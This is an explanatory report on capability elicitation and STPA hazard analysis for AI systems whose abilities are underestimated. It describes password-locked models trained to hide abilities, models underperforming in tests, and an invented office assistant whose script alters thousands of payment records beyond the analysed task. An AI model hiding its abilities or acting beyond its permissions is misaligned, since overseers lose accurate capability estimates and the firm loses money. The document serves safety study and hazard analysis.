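Prompting requires the fewest resources of any route, because it changes only the text the model receives, but it can still bring out advanced abilities. *notes on the anthropic cryptographic blogpost*, a post on LessWrong, describes how Anthropic researchers gave the company's Mythos model an initial request and then a few more prompts. About three days later, the model had found the idea for an improved cryptographic attack. The researchers then spent hundreds of hours validating the claim and preparing a paper. Someone testing a model for dangerous abilities who can't spare that time might obtain such a result and not recognise it.

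Tools and scaffolds can bring out abilities that a model does not show on its own, as they did in Fang and colleagues' hacking experiment. In Davidson and colleagues' survey, the best-performing agent on a programming benchmark assigned subtasks to copies of itself and learned from its mistakes. It needed no further training, but each answer cost about 80 times as much. That would be too expensive for a product with millions of users, though it would hardly deter someone who needs one working answer. A developer who tests only the affordable configuration will miss the performance that such a person could get.

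Spending more computation on each answer often means making more attempts. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 9.5% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, 63% within 1,000 and 95% within 3,000. To use a success, someone has to pick it out from the failures. This is easy for a software exploit, because running it shows whether it works. Testing a laboratory procedure may take weeks of experiments, so a good method of ranking candidate answers helps more than generating another thousand.

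Real attempts are not fully independent, so repeating them helps less than it would if they were. If every flaw in the hacking experiment had been equally hard and every run independent, the agent's 40% success rate per run would have risen to 92% over five runs. It reached only 87%, because the agent failed on two of the flaws in every run. For flaws like those, a tester learns more by changing the set-up than by repeating the same test.

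Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and its benefits vary widely by task. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions, more than 130 on some other language tasks, and none on many others. A safety team that tested a new fine-tuning method on the wrong benchmark could easily conclude that it had no effect. Fine-tuning doesn't always need human experts. In one of the surveyed projects, models wrote programming puzzles with solutions, a computer checked the solutions, and the developers trained on the correct ones using about 0.04% of the original training computation.

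A stronger model can also write explanations for a weaker one to learn from, and a separate model can judge the weaker one's answers. An analyst who tests each model alone will not see what the models can do together. Combining techniques can also multiply their effects. Cleaning the training data gave one model a gain of more than 67 on mathematics benchmarks, and also taking the most common of many answers raised the gain to more than 2,000.

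Some techniques for improving a model's performance work only once the model is large enough. Step-by-step prompting, for example, typically helps larger models more. A technique's failure to help last year's model is therefore little reason to leave it out when testing this year's.

### Models trained to hide an ability

All these comparisons show that a better method beat a worse one, but they can't show how much ability the better method missed. To get around this, researchers in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, so they knew in advance what the testers should be able to find.

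The researchers took a set of problems and two sources of answers, one strong and one weak, and made two kinds of training example for each problem. They trained the model to give the strong answer when a password appeared before and after the problem, and the weak answer otherwise. The default password was an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the weak examples they inserted a wrong password, such as "I bought a dog from the pet store", and in the other 20% they used none. This taught the model to respond to the password itself and ignore other odd sentences around a problem.

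The researchers then tried to recover the strong performance without the password. Suppose such a model solves 60% of the problems with the password and 10% without it, and fine-tuning raises its score without the password to 50%. The researchers have then recovered 40 of the 50 missing percentage points, or 80% of the hidden ability. With an ordinary model, they would see only the rise from 10% to 50% and could not tell whether its best possible score was 51% or 100%.

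Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to fully restore the hidden ability in these models, and training on some problems could also unlock abilities that the researchers had hidden in other areas. The choice of password made very little difference. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score answers, often worked too, but fine-tuning was less reliable when no good demonstrations were available. This is a serious limitation for the most worrying abilities, because experts can't write demonstrations of something that no human expert can do.

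It is also uncertain whether these locks resemble anything that would arise by accident. The researchers installed each lock with a fairly short round of fine-tuning, and another short round may undo it for that reason. A tendency to underperform on tests that developed over months of training could be harder to remove. The experiment still gives a strong reason to include fine-tuning in any serious search for dangerous abilities, because prompting alone could miss an ability that fine-tuning on a handful of examples would expose.

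### Bringing out an ability or creating one

When a model fails a test and then passes it after fine-tuning, the training may have revealed an existing ability or added a new one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes that post-training counts as elicitation if it makes the model more likely to do things it could already practically do, and as creation if it extends what the model can practically do. The paper is a conceptual argument, not an experiment, but the distinction is precise enough to apply.

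They start with reinforcement learning as developers commonly use it on language models. The training rewards good answers and penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. For a prompt x and an answer y, the ideal result of such training is

q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) × exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

p₀ is the probability that the original model gives the answer, q is its probability after training, R is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add to one. Training multiplies each original probability by a factor that depends on the reward.

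That multiplication can look like the sudden arrival of a new skill. A model might give the right answer once in a thousand tries and the same wrong answer the rest of the time. If the right answer's advantage in reward, divided by β, is 5, training raises the success rate to 13%. A ratio of 7 raises it to 52%, and a ratio of 9 raises it to 89%. In the last case, a benchmark that scores one attempt per question would show a jump from about 0.1% to 89%, although the original model already gave the right answer occasionally. Li and Liu call this tail reweighting and count it as elicitation.

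No reward can make an answer more likely if its original probability is exactly zero. But language models give almost any string of words some tiny probability, so a strict test of whether a behaviour is possible would count nearly everything as already present. Li and Liu therefore use "accessible support", the set of behaviours a model can practically produce with a limited amount of sampling, searching and training. Some behaviours are well within this set, and training only makes them more consistent. Others need a long chain of unlikely steps, which sampling whole answers will rarely complete. Reaching these requires changing how the model works towards an answer, for example by saving promising partial solutions or letting it consult tools. The model can't produce the remaining behaviours without new information or a different training process.

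By this account, testers cannot tell from the type of training whether it created an ability or brought out a latent one. Imitating examples can create an ability if the examples contain information the model lacked, and reinforcement learning may only amplify an ability the model already had. The most useful evidence is whether the original model ever succeeds when testers give it far more attempts.

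When fine-tuning on a thousand examples improves a model, the number of examples doesn't show whether the training created a new capability or elicited one the model already had. If each example is 500 words long, the set contains half a million words, enough for several textbooks, and it might teach a procedure that appears nowhere in the original training data. The examples might equally just show the model how to lay out an answer that it already gives once in fifty tries. Evaluators could sample the original model a few thousand times and look for successes, or fine-tune a second copy on the original model's own correct answers. If that copy improves as much as the first, outside information was probably not the cause.

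Even then, whether a fine-tuned model's skill counts as new depends on the testing budget. If the original model produces a behaviour once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who makes 100 attempts has about a 1% chance of seeing it and will probably describe the fine-tuned model's skill as new. A tester who makes 100,000 attempts is almost certain to see it. Li and Liu accept that accessible support depends on the budget and don't offer a single way to measure it. For a hazard analyst, the relevant budget is that of the most capable person who might misuse the model, which may be larger than the test team's.

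An analyst deciding whether to list a hazard can ignore whether training brought out an ability the model already had or supplied essential knowledge, because a great many people could feasibly train a model on a thousand examples. The distinction matters more when choosing safeguards. If the training only brought out the ability, other people may reach it in the released model with different examples or with none, and the developer could have found it by testing harder. If the examples supplied essential knowledge, controlling access to them might prevent the harm, although anyone who already has them may also know enough to be dangerous without the model.

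### The RSA factoring records of September 2026

RSA is a widely used encryption method that builds each public key by multiplying two large secret prime numbers. Factoring the product, which means recovering the two primes, breaks the key. The company RSA Security published a list of such products as a challenge in 1991, and in 2020 a team factored one of them, the 829-bit RSA-250. The work took roughly 2,700 core-years, equivalent to one processor core running for 2,700 years. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that tens of thousands of machines shared the work over a few months.

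The factoring record had stood for six years when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 862-bit RSA-260 on September 3, 2026, with help from the company's coding agent, Devin. On September 19, Stephen Weis of Anthropic broke the record again by using Claude to factor an 896-bit number, and published the two primes in *RSA-896* (2026).

Both of them used the number field sieve, the method behind the 2020 record, and the same open-source program, CADO-NFS. But this time the program ran on GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. A Slovak news item by kjfriedo, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, summarises Lu's technical account. Devin agents helped to write and optimise the GPU code, tune the settings and organise the runs. The calculation used about 4,900 GPU-days, which Lu valued at about $414,000, and took around two weeks.

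Claude did similar work for the second record. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that it took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, a little over twice what RSA-260 had needed. At Lu's price per GPU-day, that would cost about $930,000. Weis avoided most of that expense by using spare capacity. *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026) reports that Claude managed low-priority jobs on up to 2,048 of Anthropic's GPUs when they were free from regular work. Using 30 GPU-years in ten days implies that about 1,100 GPUs were running on average.

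The model's share of the credit is uncertain. People supplied the mathematics, the original software and the choice of target, and the hardware's contribution is harder to isolate. Before Lu explained his method, Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on the 2020 record, said in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that RSA-260 should take about three times as much computation as RSA-250. That would be about 8,100 core-years. Lu needed 13.4 GPU-years, so each GPU did the work of about 600 processor cores. But this ratio reflects both the speed of the chips and the quality of the code that the agents helped to write, and nobody has published a run that separates the two.

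Thomé also thought RSA-260 "certainly feasible", so experts could probably have factored it without AI agents. The agents' distinctive contribution was the skilled engineering work of moving a complicated program to new hardware, tuning it and keeping it running. Two records in 16 days after a gap of six years suggest that the need for this work had been an obstacle, though perhaps few people with enough GPUs had tried. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) likewise attributes the second record to coordinating computing capacity.

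Lu and Weis were not typical users, since both worked for AI companies and Weis had access to a large fleet of GPUs. Someone with the same agents but without those GPUs would have had to pay several hundred thousand dollars. The capability therefore came from the combination of a model, an open-source program, a person who knew what to attempt, and a lot of hardware. A developer could have tested whether a model could invent factoring algorithms, correctly found that it couldn't, and still missed this capability.

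Outsiders would have struggled to detect the model's part in the result. Scientific American initially reported that Lu had apparently used no AI to factor RSA-260, and Lu had joked about "good old paper and pencil". The magazine could check the answer with a simple division, but the answer didn't show how Lu had reached it. Cognition's account appeared six days after the factoring.

The practical danger is limited for now. Current systems use keys of about 2,000 bits or more, which Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, describes as still out of reach of ordinary computers. Weis considers older 1,024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations with data-centre GPU fleets. In November, Google DeepMind's agents went beyond engineering and, working with cryptographers, found methods that need fewer resources to factor 1,024-bit keys and to forge signatures made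 with them (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

### How developers allow for later enhancements

Large AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. Some developers have tried to allow for enhancements by repeating their tests. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to retest models after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no better measure of such progress.

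Scheduling retests by the calendar is crude because it assumes that enhancements arrive at a steady rate. Both RSA records fell within a single three-month interval, and a competent programmer could write a scaffold like Fang and colleagues' in days. Compute-equivalent gain would be a more informative measure if developers could estimate it for dangerous tasks. Retesting also helps only if the testers adopt the new techniques, since running the same test on the same model with the same tools will give the same score.

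Davidson and colleagues suggested another approach, a "safety buffer". A developer would switch on protective measures when a model reached a level of ability somewhat below the one thought dangerous, leaving room for any ability users might add. The right size for the buffer depends on how well a model's failure on a test shows that it lacks an ability. In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), for instance, failure on a set of hacking tasks counts as evidence only if the tasks and test conditions represent real use.

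The most detailed grading of the frameworks came from SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk management, in December 2025. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its best-scoring peer on each criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not doing what a competitor already does.

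The most relevant scores here are for risk identification, where the median was 16%. The companies' frameworks mostly name categories of risk in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and test for those. Better elicitation may then expose a stronger form of a danger already on the list, but most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds, had a median of 17%. Combining the best practices of all twelve companies would score only 39% in this area, compared with 75% for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risks may still need to be developed.

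The percentages grade companies' documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The assessors scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They also took their standard from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, helped write the assessment. Someone who rejects that standard could reasonably dispute the percentages, but the companies made almost no commitments to search for unknown risks, however the criteria are weighted.

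Vague wording also has legal consequences. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions. A company that has promised only to consider retesting when better scaffolds appear can decide against it without clearly breaking its promise. Stelling and colleagues argue that developers should keep checking their safeguards throughout a model's life, since better scaffolding can make them inadequate even when the model has not changed.

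## Hazard analysis when the controller underestimates the system

A safeguard chosen to match a model's measured abilities may be too weak for its actual abilities. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats this as an error in a controller's process model, because whoever controls the system believes it can do less than it can. Several groups have recently applied STPA to AI systems and encountered such errors. An invented example shows how the method deals with them.

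### Four steps applied to an office assistant

A firm that sells building materials buys an assistant built on a general-purpose language model. The assistant reads a shared mailbox, answers routine questions and copies suppliers' invoices into the accounts software, using the same on-screen forms as a human bookkeeper. An office manager sets its permissions and gives it tasks. Each Thursday a finance clerk checks the week's entries and approves the payments. The accounts software can also run scripts, small programs that change many records at once, including payments awaiting approval. The assistant has a bookkeeper's account, which comes with this feature switched on. During a trial, none of the scripts it wrote would run, so the manager leaves the feature on and the analyst records the assumption that the assistant cannot write working programs.

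The first step of STPA defines the purpose of the analysis. Everyone with a stake in the system says what they value, and the analyst restates each answer as a loss. The losses here include money going to someone the firm does not owe (L-1) and outsiders learning confidential facts about customers or staff (L-2). The analyst then draws the system's boundary around the parts the firm has some control over, which include permissions, tasks and the Thursday check. The vendor's training of the model and the people who email the firm are outside the boundary.

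Next come the hazards. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten and leaving out the word "unsafe", because the hazards are meant to define what unsafe means. Two will do for the firm:

- H-1: Payment instructions in the system do not match what the firm owes (leads to L-1).
- H-2: The system sends confidential information to someone not entitled to it (leads to L-2).

Inverting H-1 gives the safety constraint that payment instructions must match what the firm owes. Leveson and Thomas also teach constraints that begin with "if" and apply once the hazard has occurred. For example, if two aircraft come too close, someone or something must detect it and prevent a collision. For the firm, if a payment instruction is wrong, somebody must notice before the money leaves. Neither constraint specifies a solution yet, so the firm can still consider different ones.

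The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who can give commands to whom and what information comes back. Drawing a command on the diagram does not imply that anyone will obey it. Set out as a table, the firm's control structure looks like this:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback | Beliefs (process model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office manager | Sets the assistant's permissions, gives it tasks | Weekly summary of finished tasks | The assistant fills in forms and cannot program |
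| Assistant | Enters invoices, sends replies | Incoming email, confirmation screens | Whatever it infers about suppliers and invoices |
| Finance clerk | Approves or rejects payments | List of the week's entries | Each entry comes from one invoice |

The assistant controls the accounts and is itself controlled by the office manager, which STPA allows. To find out what feedback a controller needs, analysts work backwards from its responsibilities. Leveson and Thomas use the example of an aircraft's brake unit, which has to pulse the brakes during a skid. To detect a skid, it needs the wheel speeds. The office manager has to keep the assistant's permissions in line with its abilities, and so needs to know what those abilities are, but the weekly summary doesn't include them.

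In the third step, the analyst takes each command and looks for circumstances in which it could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways this can happen. For the manager's command to restrict the assistant's permissions, the entries might be:

| How the command goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The manager leaves scripts switched on for an assistant that can write working programs (H-1) |
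| Given when it should not be | The manager stops the assistant entering invoices just before a payment run, so the list of payments is out of date (H-1) |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The manager switches scripts off after the assistant has already run one on the week's payments (H-1) |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | The manager switches scripts off for a trial month, then restores them although the vendor has since changed the model (H-1) |

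Each entry has to state the real circumstances that make the command, or its absence, dangerous. STPA is a worst-case method, so an entry stays on the list even if another safeguard might catch the consequences. The manager's mistake therefore belongs there even though the clerk checks the payments. But an analyst who accepts that the assistant cannot program would list only the badly timed ban on entering invoices, because the other entries describe circumstances that would never arise if that were true.

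The fourth step looks for loss scenarios, the reasons why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a good command might have no effect. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, use four questions to organise the search. Applied to the manager and the scripts, they give these answers:

- Could the controller have correct feedback and still choose badly? The manager knows that the assistant has started writing scripts but leaves them on because they save time.
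- Could the feedback be wrong, late or missing? The weekly summary lists finished tasks without saying how the assistant did them, so the manager goes on believing that it cannot program.
- Could a correct command fail to get through? The manager switches scripts off but closes the settings page without saving.
- Could the command arrive and not have the expected effect? The software applies new permissions only from the assistant's next login.

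### Removing the assumption

Suppose the firm finishes the analysis with the assumption in place and adopts a few safeguards. The clerk compares every entry with its invoice, only the clerk's account can approve payments, the manager reads any outgoing email with an attachment, and another company keeps a nightly copy of the accounts. The firm makes no rule about scripts because nobody sees a need for one.

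The vendor then replaces the model with a better one. The manager asks the assistant to tidy up duplicate entries in the supplier list, and it writes a script that works. The script merges two firms with similar names, so payments due to one now carry the other's bank details. Nobody has attacked the firm, and the assistant has done roughly what the manager asked. The clerk usually checks about 200 entries a week, which takes an hour and 40 minutes at half a minute each. The script has changed 6,000 records, which would take 50 hours to check at the same pace.

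| Constraint | What enforces it | If the assistant can write working programs |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant does not alter payments | Its lack of skill | Fails |
| The clerk compares every entry with its invoice | The clerk's time | Fails once a script changes thousands of records |
| The manager reads outgoing email with attachments | The manager's time | Holds only while the number of messages stays small |
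| Only the clerk can approve payments | A permission in the accounts software | Holds, though the clerk may approve a wrong payment |
| Another company keeps a copy of the accounts | Separate storage | Holds for the records but cannot bring back money |

The clerk's check depended on the assistant working at about the speed of a person filling in forms, although it had seemed independent of the assumption. An analyst can find such dependencies before an accident by examining each constraint in turn, supposing that the assistant is much more capable than the tests suggested. The analyst does not need to know which new ability will appear, because several could overwhelm the clerk and the remedy for all of them is the same limit on how many records the assistant may change in a day.

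### Lack of skill and lack of permission

Before the accident, the manager could have defended the set-up by saying that the assistant lacked the skill to alter payments. Afterwards, with scripts switched off and payments locked, the manager can say that the assistant's account has no permission to alter them. The firm has much better grounds for believing the claim about permission.

The skill belongs to a model that the vendor trained and can replace. The firm's evidence about the skill was a failed trial, and better prompts or tools can turn such failures into successes. The permission is a setting in the firm's own software, and a better model does not change it. The manager can look up the setting, then log in to the assistant's account and try to alter a payment to confirm that the software blocks the change.

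Carlucci and colleagues propose roughly this constraint, that an AI system should have only the permissions its current task requires and that somebody must keep adjusting them as the task proceeds. This helps an analyst because the right permissions depend on the task, which the firm understands, and hardly at all on the assistant's abilities. If copying invoices does not require scripts, the firm can switch them off without determining whether the assistant could use them.

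Even so, the permission restrains the assistant only up to some level of ability, because the accounts software enforces it and software has flaws. An assistant that can write ordinary scripts but knows nothing about exploiting flaws could not bypass the permission. Fang and colleagues' GPT-4 agent, which could exploit known flaws, might have been a danger to a firm that neglected its updates, and a model that finds new flaws could threaten even a firm that installs every update promptly. Carlucci and colleagues also assume that restricted environments have known weaknesses, because some have already failed. The permission also covers only direct changes to payments. The clerk still relies on figures that the assistant typed in, so money can go to the wrong place if the assistant misreads an invoice.

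The firm has therefore replaced the assumption "it cannot write working programs" with "it cannot break the accounts software". This improves safety, because the system would need considerably more ability to break the software than to write a working program. The new assumption is still about capability, so the analyst should record it beside the constraint that depends on it.

### Errors in both directions

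In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) compiled a table of prompts to help analysts look for loss scenarios. They examined each part of a simple arrangement, in which people control a system that contains an AI model, and considered how the characteristics of AI might make that part inadequate. The table lists underestimated capability as a fault in the controller's process model. The people in charge think the AI is weaker than it is, either because new capabilities have emerged or because it performed below its ability in tests, so they use safeguards designed for a weaker system. The table also lists overestimated capability, in which people rely on the AI for a job and then find that it cannot do it.

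The manager at the building-materials firm underestimated the assistant's ability to program and overestimated its judgement about which suppliers were the same. If the assistant had been unable to program, it would have merged a few suppliers by hand and the clerk could have caught the errors. The script would have done no harm if the assistant's judgement had been better.

No single estimate of the assistant's ability guards against both overestimating and underestimating it. The process model should include a high estimate for judging what damage the assistant could do, and a low one for work the firm relies on, such as spotting fraudulent invoices.

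Barrett and colleagues describe a related fault in the control algorithm, the rules by which a controller chooses commands. Constraints that were right at first can become inadequate as capabilities advance. A manager who wrongly believes that the assistant cannot program needs better information. If the manager knows that it can, but the firm's rules still call for one check a week, the firm has to change the rules.

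Barrett and colleagues considered only systems already in operation when they made the table. They deliberately left out systems in which an AI does the controlling, groups of interacting AI agents, and people who set out to undermine the controls. They tried the table on one hypothetical system, an intelligence agency's use of AI agents to flag bomb threats in chat messages, and found that many of its rows applied. Since they wrote both the table and the example, this is weak evidence that other analysts would find more hazards by using it.

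### Abilities that change after the analysis

A correct analysis can also become wrong later. Leveson describes how this contributed to a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Workers had replaced the catalyst pellets in a reactor and were warming it up with liquid ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that the catalyst and the ethylbenzene could not react, and tests had once shown this. But the catalyst's composition had changed over the years, and nobody had repeated the tests. The two reacted, and although the safety equipment worked as designed, the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it and the reactor exploded.

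The changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell plants, though none had ended in an explosion. Leveson counts the hazard analysts' own incorrect mental model among the important causes. With AI systems, too, the analyst and the controller may well share a false belief because both have read the same test report. Writing the belief down as part of the process model makes it easier for others to question, but the analyst may see no reason to question it.

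In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems and found that evolving capabilities create a distinct class of loss scenario. The first system was a linear regression model that a Dutch hospital was developing to estimate premature babies' risk of sepsis. The second was a program, under development by researchers in Canada, that learns by trial and error how much insulin an artificial pancreas should deliver. The third case covered image generators that artists use to make storyboards for videos. In all three, retraining, an update or a wider range of uses could make the existing safeguards inadequate without any part of the system failing. Rismani and colleagues write that standard STPA does not typically consider such scenarios, because analysts have applied it to systems with fixed capabilities. They added the class to a guide called PHASE (Process-oriented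 Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

The hospital case shows how wider use can change the control structure while the model stays the same. The sepsis alarm is feedback to doctors if they are allowed to ignore it, but it becomes a command if the hospital requires them to act on it, which puts the program above the doctors in the diagram. A false alarm then has different consequences, and the analyst has to redo the later steps.

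The PHASE guide also suggests that a generative system's new capabilities may appear as new control actions. In the office, the assistant could give the accounts software the command "run a script", but an analyst who believed the assistant could not program would have left that command off the diagram. Leveson and Thomas say that their four categories cover every way in which a control action can be unsafe. But the analyst applies those categories only to the commands on the diagram, so even a careful third step would not examine a missing command.

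The case studies give less detail on evolving capabilities than on more familiar causes. Rismani and colleagues list seven loss scenarios for the artificial pancreas in operation, including poor training of the algorithm, a broken glucose sensor and a damaged pump, and none involves a new ability. The class of evolving capabilities also concerns change over time, so it does not obviously cover an ability that a model had from the start but nobody brought out. Harder testing might reveal such an ability, but closer attention to updates would not.

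### Safeguards that no longer match the model

Carlucci and colleagues analysed a generic AI developer whose engineers use an AI agent to write and change the company's own code. They reconstructed the developer's controls from documents that real developers have published. One of the eight hazards they identified is a mismatch between the safeguards and the deployed model's actual capabilities or autonomy. The possible losses include stolen company secrets and the loss of human control over the company's code and computers.

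They derive a constraint with two main levels from this hazard. The basic requirement is that safeguards must always match or exceed what the model can actually do. If they fall short, the company must detect the mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or confine the model to work that the existing ones can cover. (An appendix adds what to do once losses have occurred: stop the model, audit what it did, and put it back to work only when the safeguards suit the capability it has demonstrated.)

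A company cannot confirm that it meets the basic requirement without knowing the model's actual capabilities. It can confirm only that its safeguards are adequate for the capabilities it has measured. Detecting a mismatch between actual and measured capabilities is therefore important, and the wrong feedback can prevent it. One cause that Carlucci and colleagues list is feedback that is accurate but measures the wrong property. For example, the office manager might receive a monthly score for how accurately the assistant copies invoices. Even an excellent score could contain no information about the assistant's programming ability.

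Confining the model requires less knowledge. When the vendor announces a new version, the firm can restrict the assistant to drafting replies until somebody has tested it. The manager can give that order without knowing what the new version can do.

Replacing a model can suddenly create the mismatch, because the new agent behaves differently while the monitoring is still tuned to its predecessor. This could happen if a company lets its staff use a new model before testing is complete or before it has adjusted the monitors. Carlucci and colleagues identified this danger with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which looks for ways ordinary variation in several activities can combine to cause an accident. FRAM normally assumes that technology varies little, but they had to drop that assumption for an AI agent.

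Safeguards can also weaken gradually. Managers grant exceptions to the permission rules and remove alerts that have never caught anything, while code changes increase faster than the time reviewers have to check them. A review every few months has a fair chance of catching this drift, but it could come months too late after a model swap, so the swap itself has to trigger a check. The building-materials firm may not notice a swap, because the assistant keeps its name, login and place in the mailbox.

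Detection also has to be fast enough for somebody to act. In one unsafe control action in the study, an oversight team shuts down the agent only after it has produced harmful output. The team may have seen the problem and been waiting for approval, or the warning may have been sitting in a queue. Inspecting each component would reveal no fault in either case. Carlucci and colleagues had no operating data from any company, so they could not establish how often such delays or mismatches occur.

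### Defining where the system operates

In STPA, analysts judge every command by its circumstances. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft's brake command, which is necessary on landing but may be disastrous during take-off. In 2023 the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf applied similar reasoning to whole AI systems. She argued that assessing their risks requires a defined operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. Engineers of self-driving cars specify this domain by conditions such as road type, speed and weather. McDermid, Jia and Habli's electric motor example supports her argument, since the motor was harder to analyse for every possible vehicle than for one actual car.

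The usual reply is that a general-purpose model has no such domain. People use the same model to write letters, debug software and answer customers, and that breadth is much of its selling point. Taken strictly, Khlaaf's requirement means that nobody can assess the risks of such a model until someone narrows its use. That is a good argument against putting one in charge of a power station, but it is less help to a developer or a government deciding whether to release a model that people will use however they choose.

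Rismani and colleagues responded by drawing boundaries around particular uses. For the image generators, "use of the demo" was too vague a boundary, because nobody could tell which hazards anyone inside it could control. They settled on making and distributing one kind of output, a storyboard for a video. Within that boundary, people can limit the spread of false or harmful images by choosing which prompts to enter, which filters to apply and whether to publish. They also drew boundaries around preparing the training data and integrating the model with its filters, where developers make the decisions. They avoided drawing one around the model alone, since developers have little control over what it learns.

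This approach suits the building-materials firm. "Copying suppliers' invoices into this accounts software" involves a handful of people, a short list of commands and losses that everyone understands. But defining the use on paper does not remove the model's other abilities. The assistant could write programs although its job did not require it, and the request to tidy the supplier list fell outside the use the firm had analysed. Carlucci and colleagues therefore require a company to define the work for which it has validated an AI system and to enforce those limits. The firm could do this by giving the assistant an account that accepts only invoice entries.

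A developer can use the same method for its own decisions about training and release, and for some common uses of its product. Its customers will choose the other uses. For harms that depend mainly on the model's raw ability, such as breaking into other people's computers, the most important use may be one that no customer has described to the developer, and an analysis bounded by known uses will leave it out.

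### How much depends on the analyst

Analysts using STPA have to choose the system boundary, the losses and the controllers. Carlucci and colleagues accept that another team, given the same documents, could well have drawn a different control structure and listed different hazards, and they present their results as one defensible application of the method. In their view, STPA lets others inspect these judgements but does not eliminate them.

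Rismani and colleagues similarly admit that PHASE's flexibility lets an analyst include social causes, such as a safety team with too little time to review a dataset, but a less careful analyst can leave them out. The lead author carried out the case studies, and co-authors and subject experts reviewed the results. The researchers recommend that several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists, and they acknowledge that three cases cannot represent all AI systems.

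A language model can also widen the search by suggesting scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues used one to generate about 250 loss scenarios, checked them, and had a second instance group them into about 30 general types. They warn that using the model may have skewed which scenarios they considered and does not guarantee full coverage. They also declined to rank their hazards, because public records contain too little information on how often such events happen or how bad they would be.

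Leveson and Thomas report that, in every comparison so far, STPA has found all the causal scenarios that older methods found, and many more. But Leveson, who created the accident model behind STPA, writes that very few of these comparisons are scientific. The one she considers most useful was at a fertiliser plant, where an expert team using the older HAZOP method recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement connected with a later hydrogen fire. This finding does not show how well STPA works on a system whose abilities are still unknown. Barrett and colleagues did not compare their approach with others, and state that no technique, including STPA, is guaranteed to find every hazard.

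Two competent analysts could therefore reach different conclusions about the office assistant. One who has watched a recent model write a working script would list scripts as a danger. Another who has only the trial report might not, but could still protect the firm by treating "it cannot program" as a belief that may be false and working out which constraints would hold even if the assistant could program.

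## How toxicology handles untested substances

Toxicologists, like analysts of a system whose capabilities are unknown, often have to make decisions before anyone has run the relevant tests. Canada's official list of chemicals in commerce has more than 26,000 entries, and many lack data on toxicity, exposure or both. *Implementing In Vitro Bioactivity Data to Modernize Priority Setting of Chemical Inventories* (Beal, Gagne et al., 2021) reports that governments have traditionally chosen which chemicals to assess by how much data existed rather than by how dangerous the chemicals might be. A chemical could therefore escape attention because nobody had studied it. Toxicologists have developed default rules for untested substances, many of them now decades old.

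### Hazard, exposure and identity

In toxicology, a hazard is the potential of a substance to cause harm, whereas in STPA it is a state of a system. Exposure is how much of the substance reaches people. Nicolas, Linakis and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating provisional margins of exposure for data-poor chemicals using high-throughput computational methods*, combine the two in a ratio:

margin of exposure = dose of concern / estimated exposure

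The dose of concern might be the highest dose that did animals no harm. If rats tolerate 10 mg per kilogram of body weight per day and people take in 0.01 mg per kilogram per day, the margin, which is the dose of concern divided by exposure, is 1,000. A margin below 1 means people may already be taking in more than the dose of concern. Because the margin depends on exposure as well as hazard, a toxicologist who knows little about the hazard can still reach a useful conclusion if exposure is low enough.

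Most methods for assessing untested substances start from the chemical structure. They can be used for a flavouring or a pesticide's breakdown product that nobody has ever fed to an animal, provided chemists know its exact structure. They can't be applied directly to the residues in a batch of used drinks bottles, because the bottles may carry traces of whatever their owners later kept in them, and a recycler can't list those chemicals in advance.

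### Uncertainty factors

When animal tests exist, toxicologists usually start from the no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose at which researchers saw no harm. The NOAEL depends partly on which doses the researchers chose. If they tested 1, 10 and 100 mg/kg and saw harm only at 100, the NOAEL is 10 mg/kg, although harm might begin at 15 or 90.

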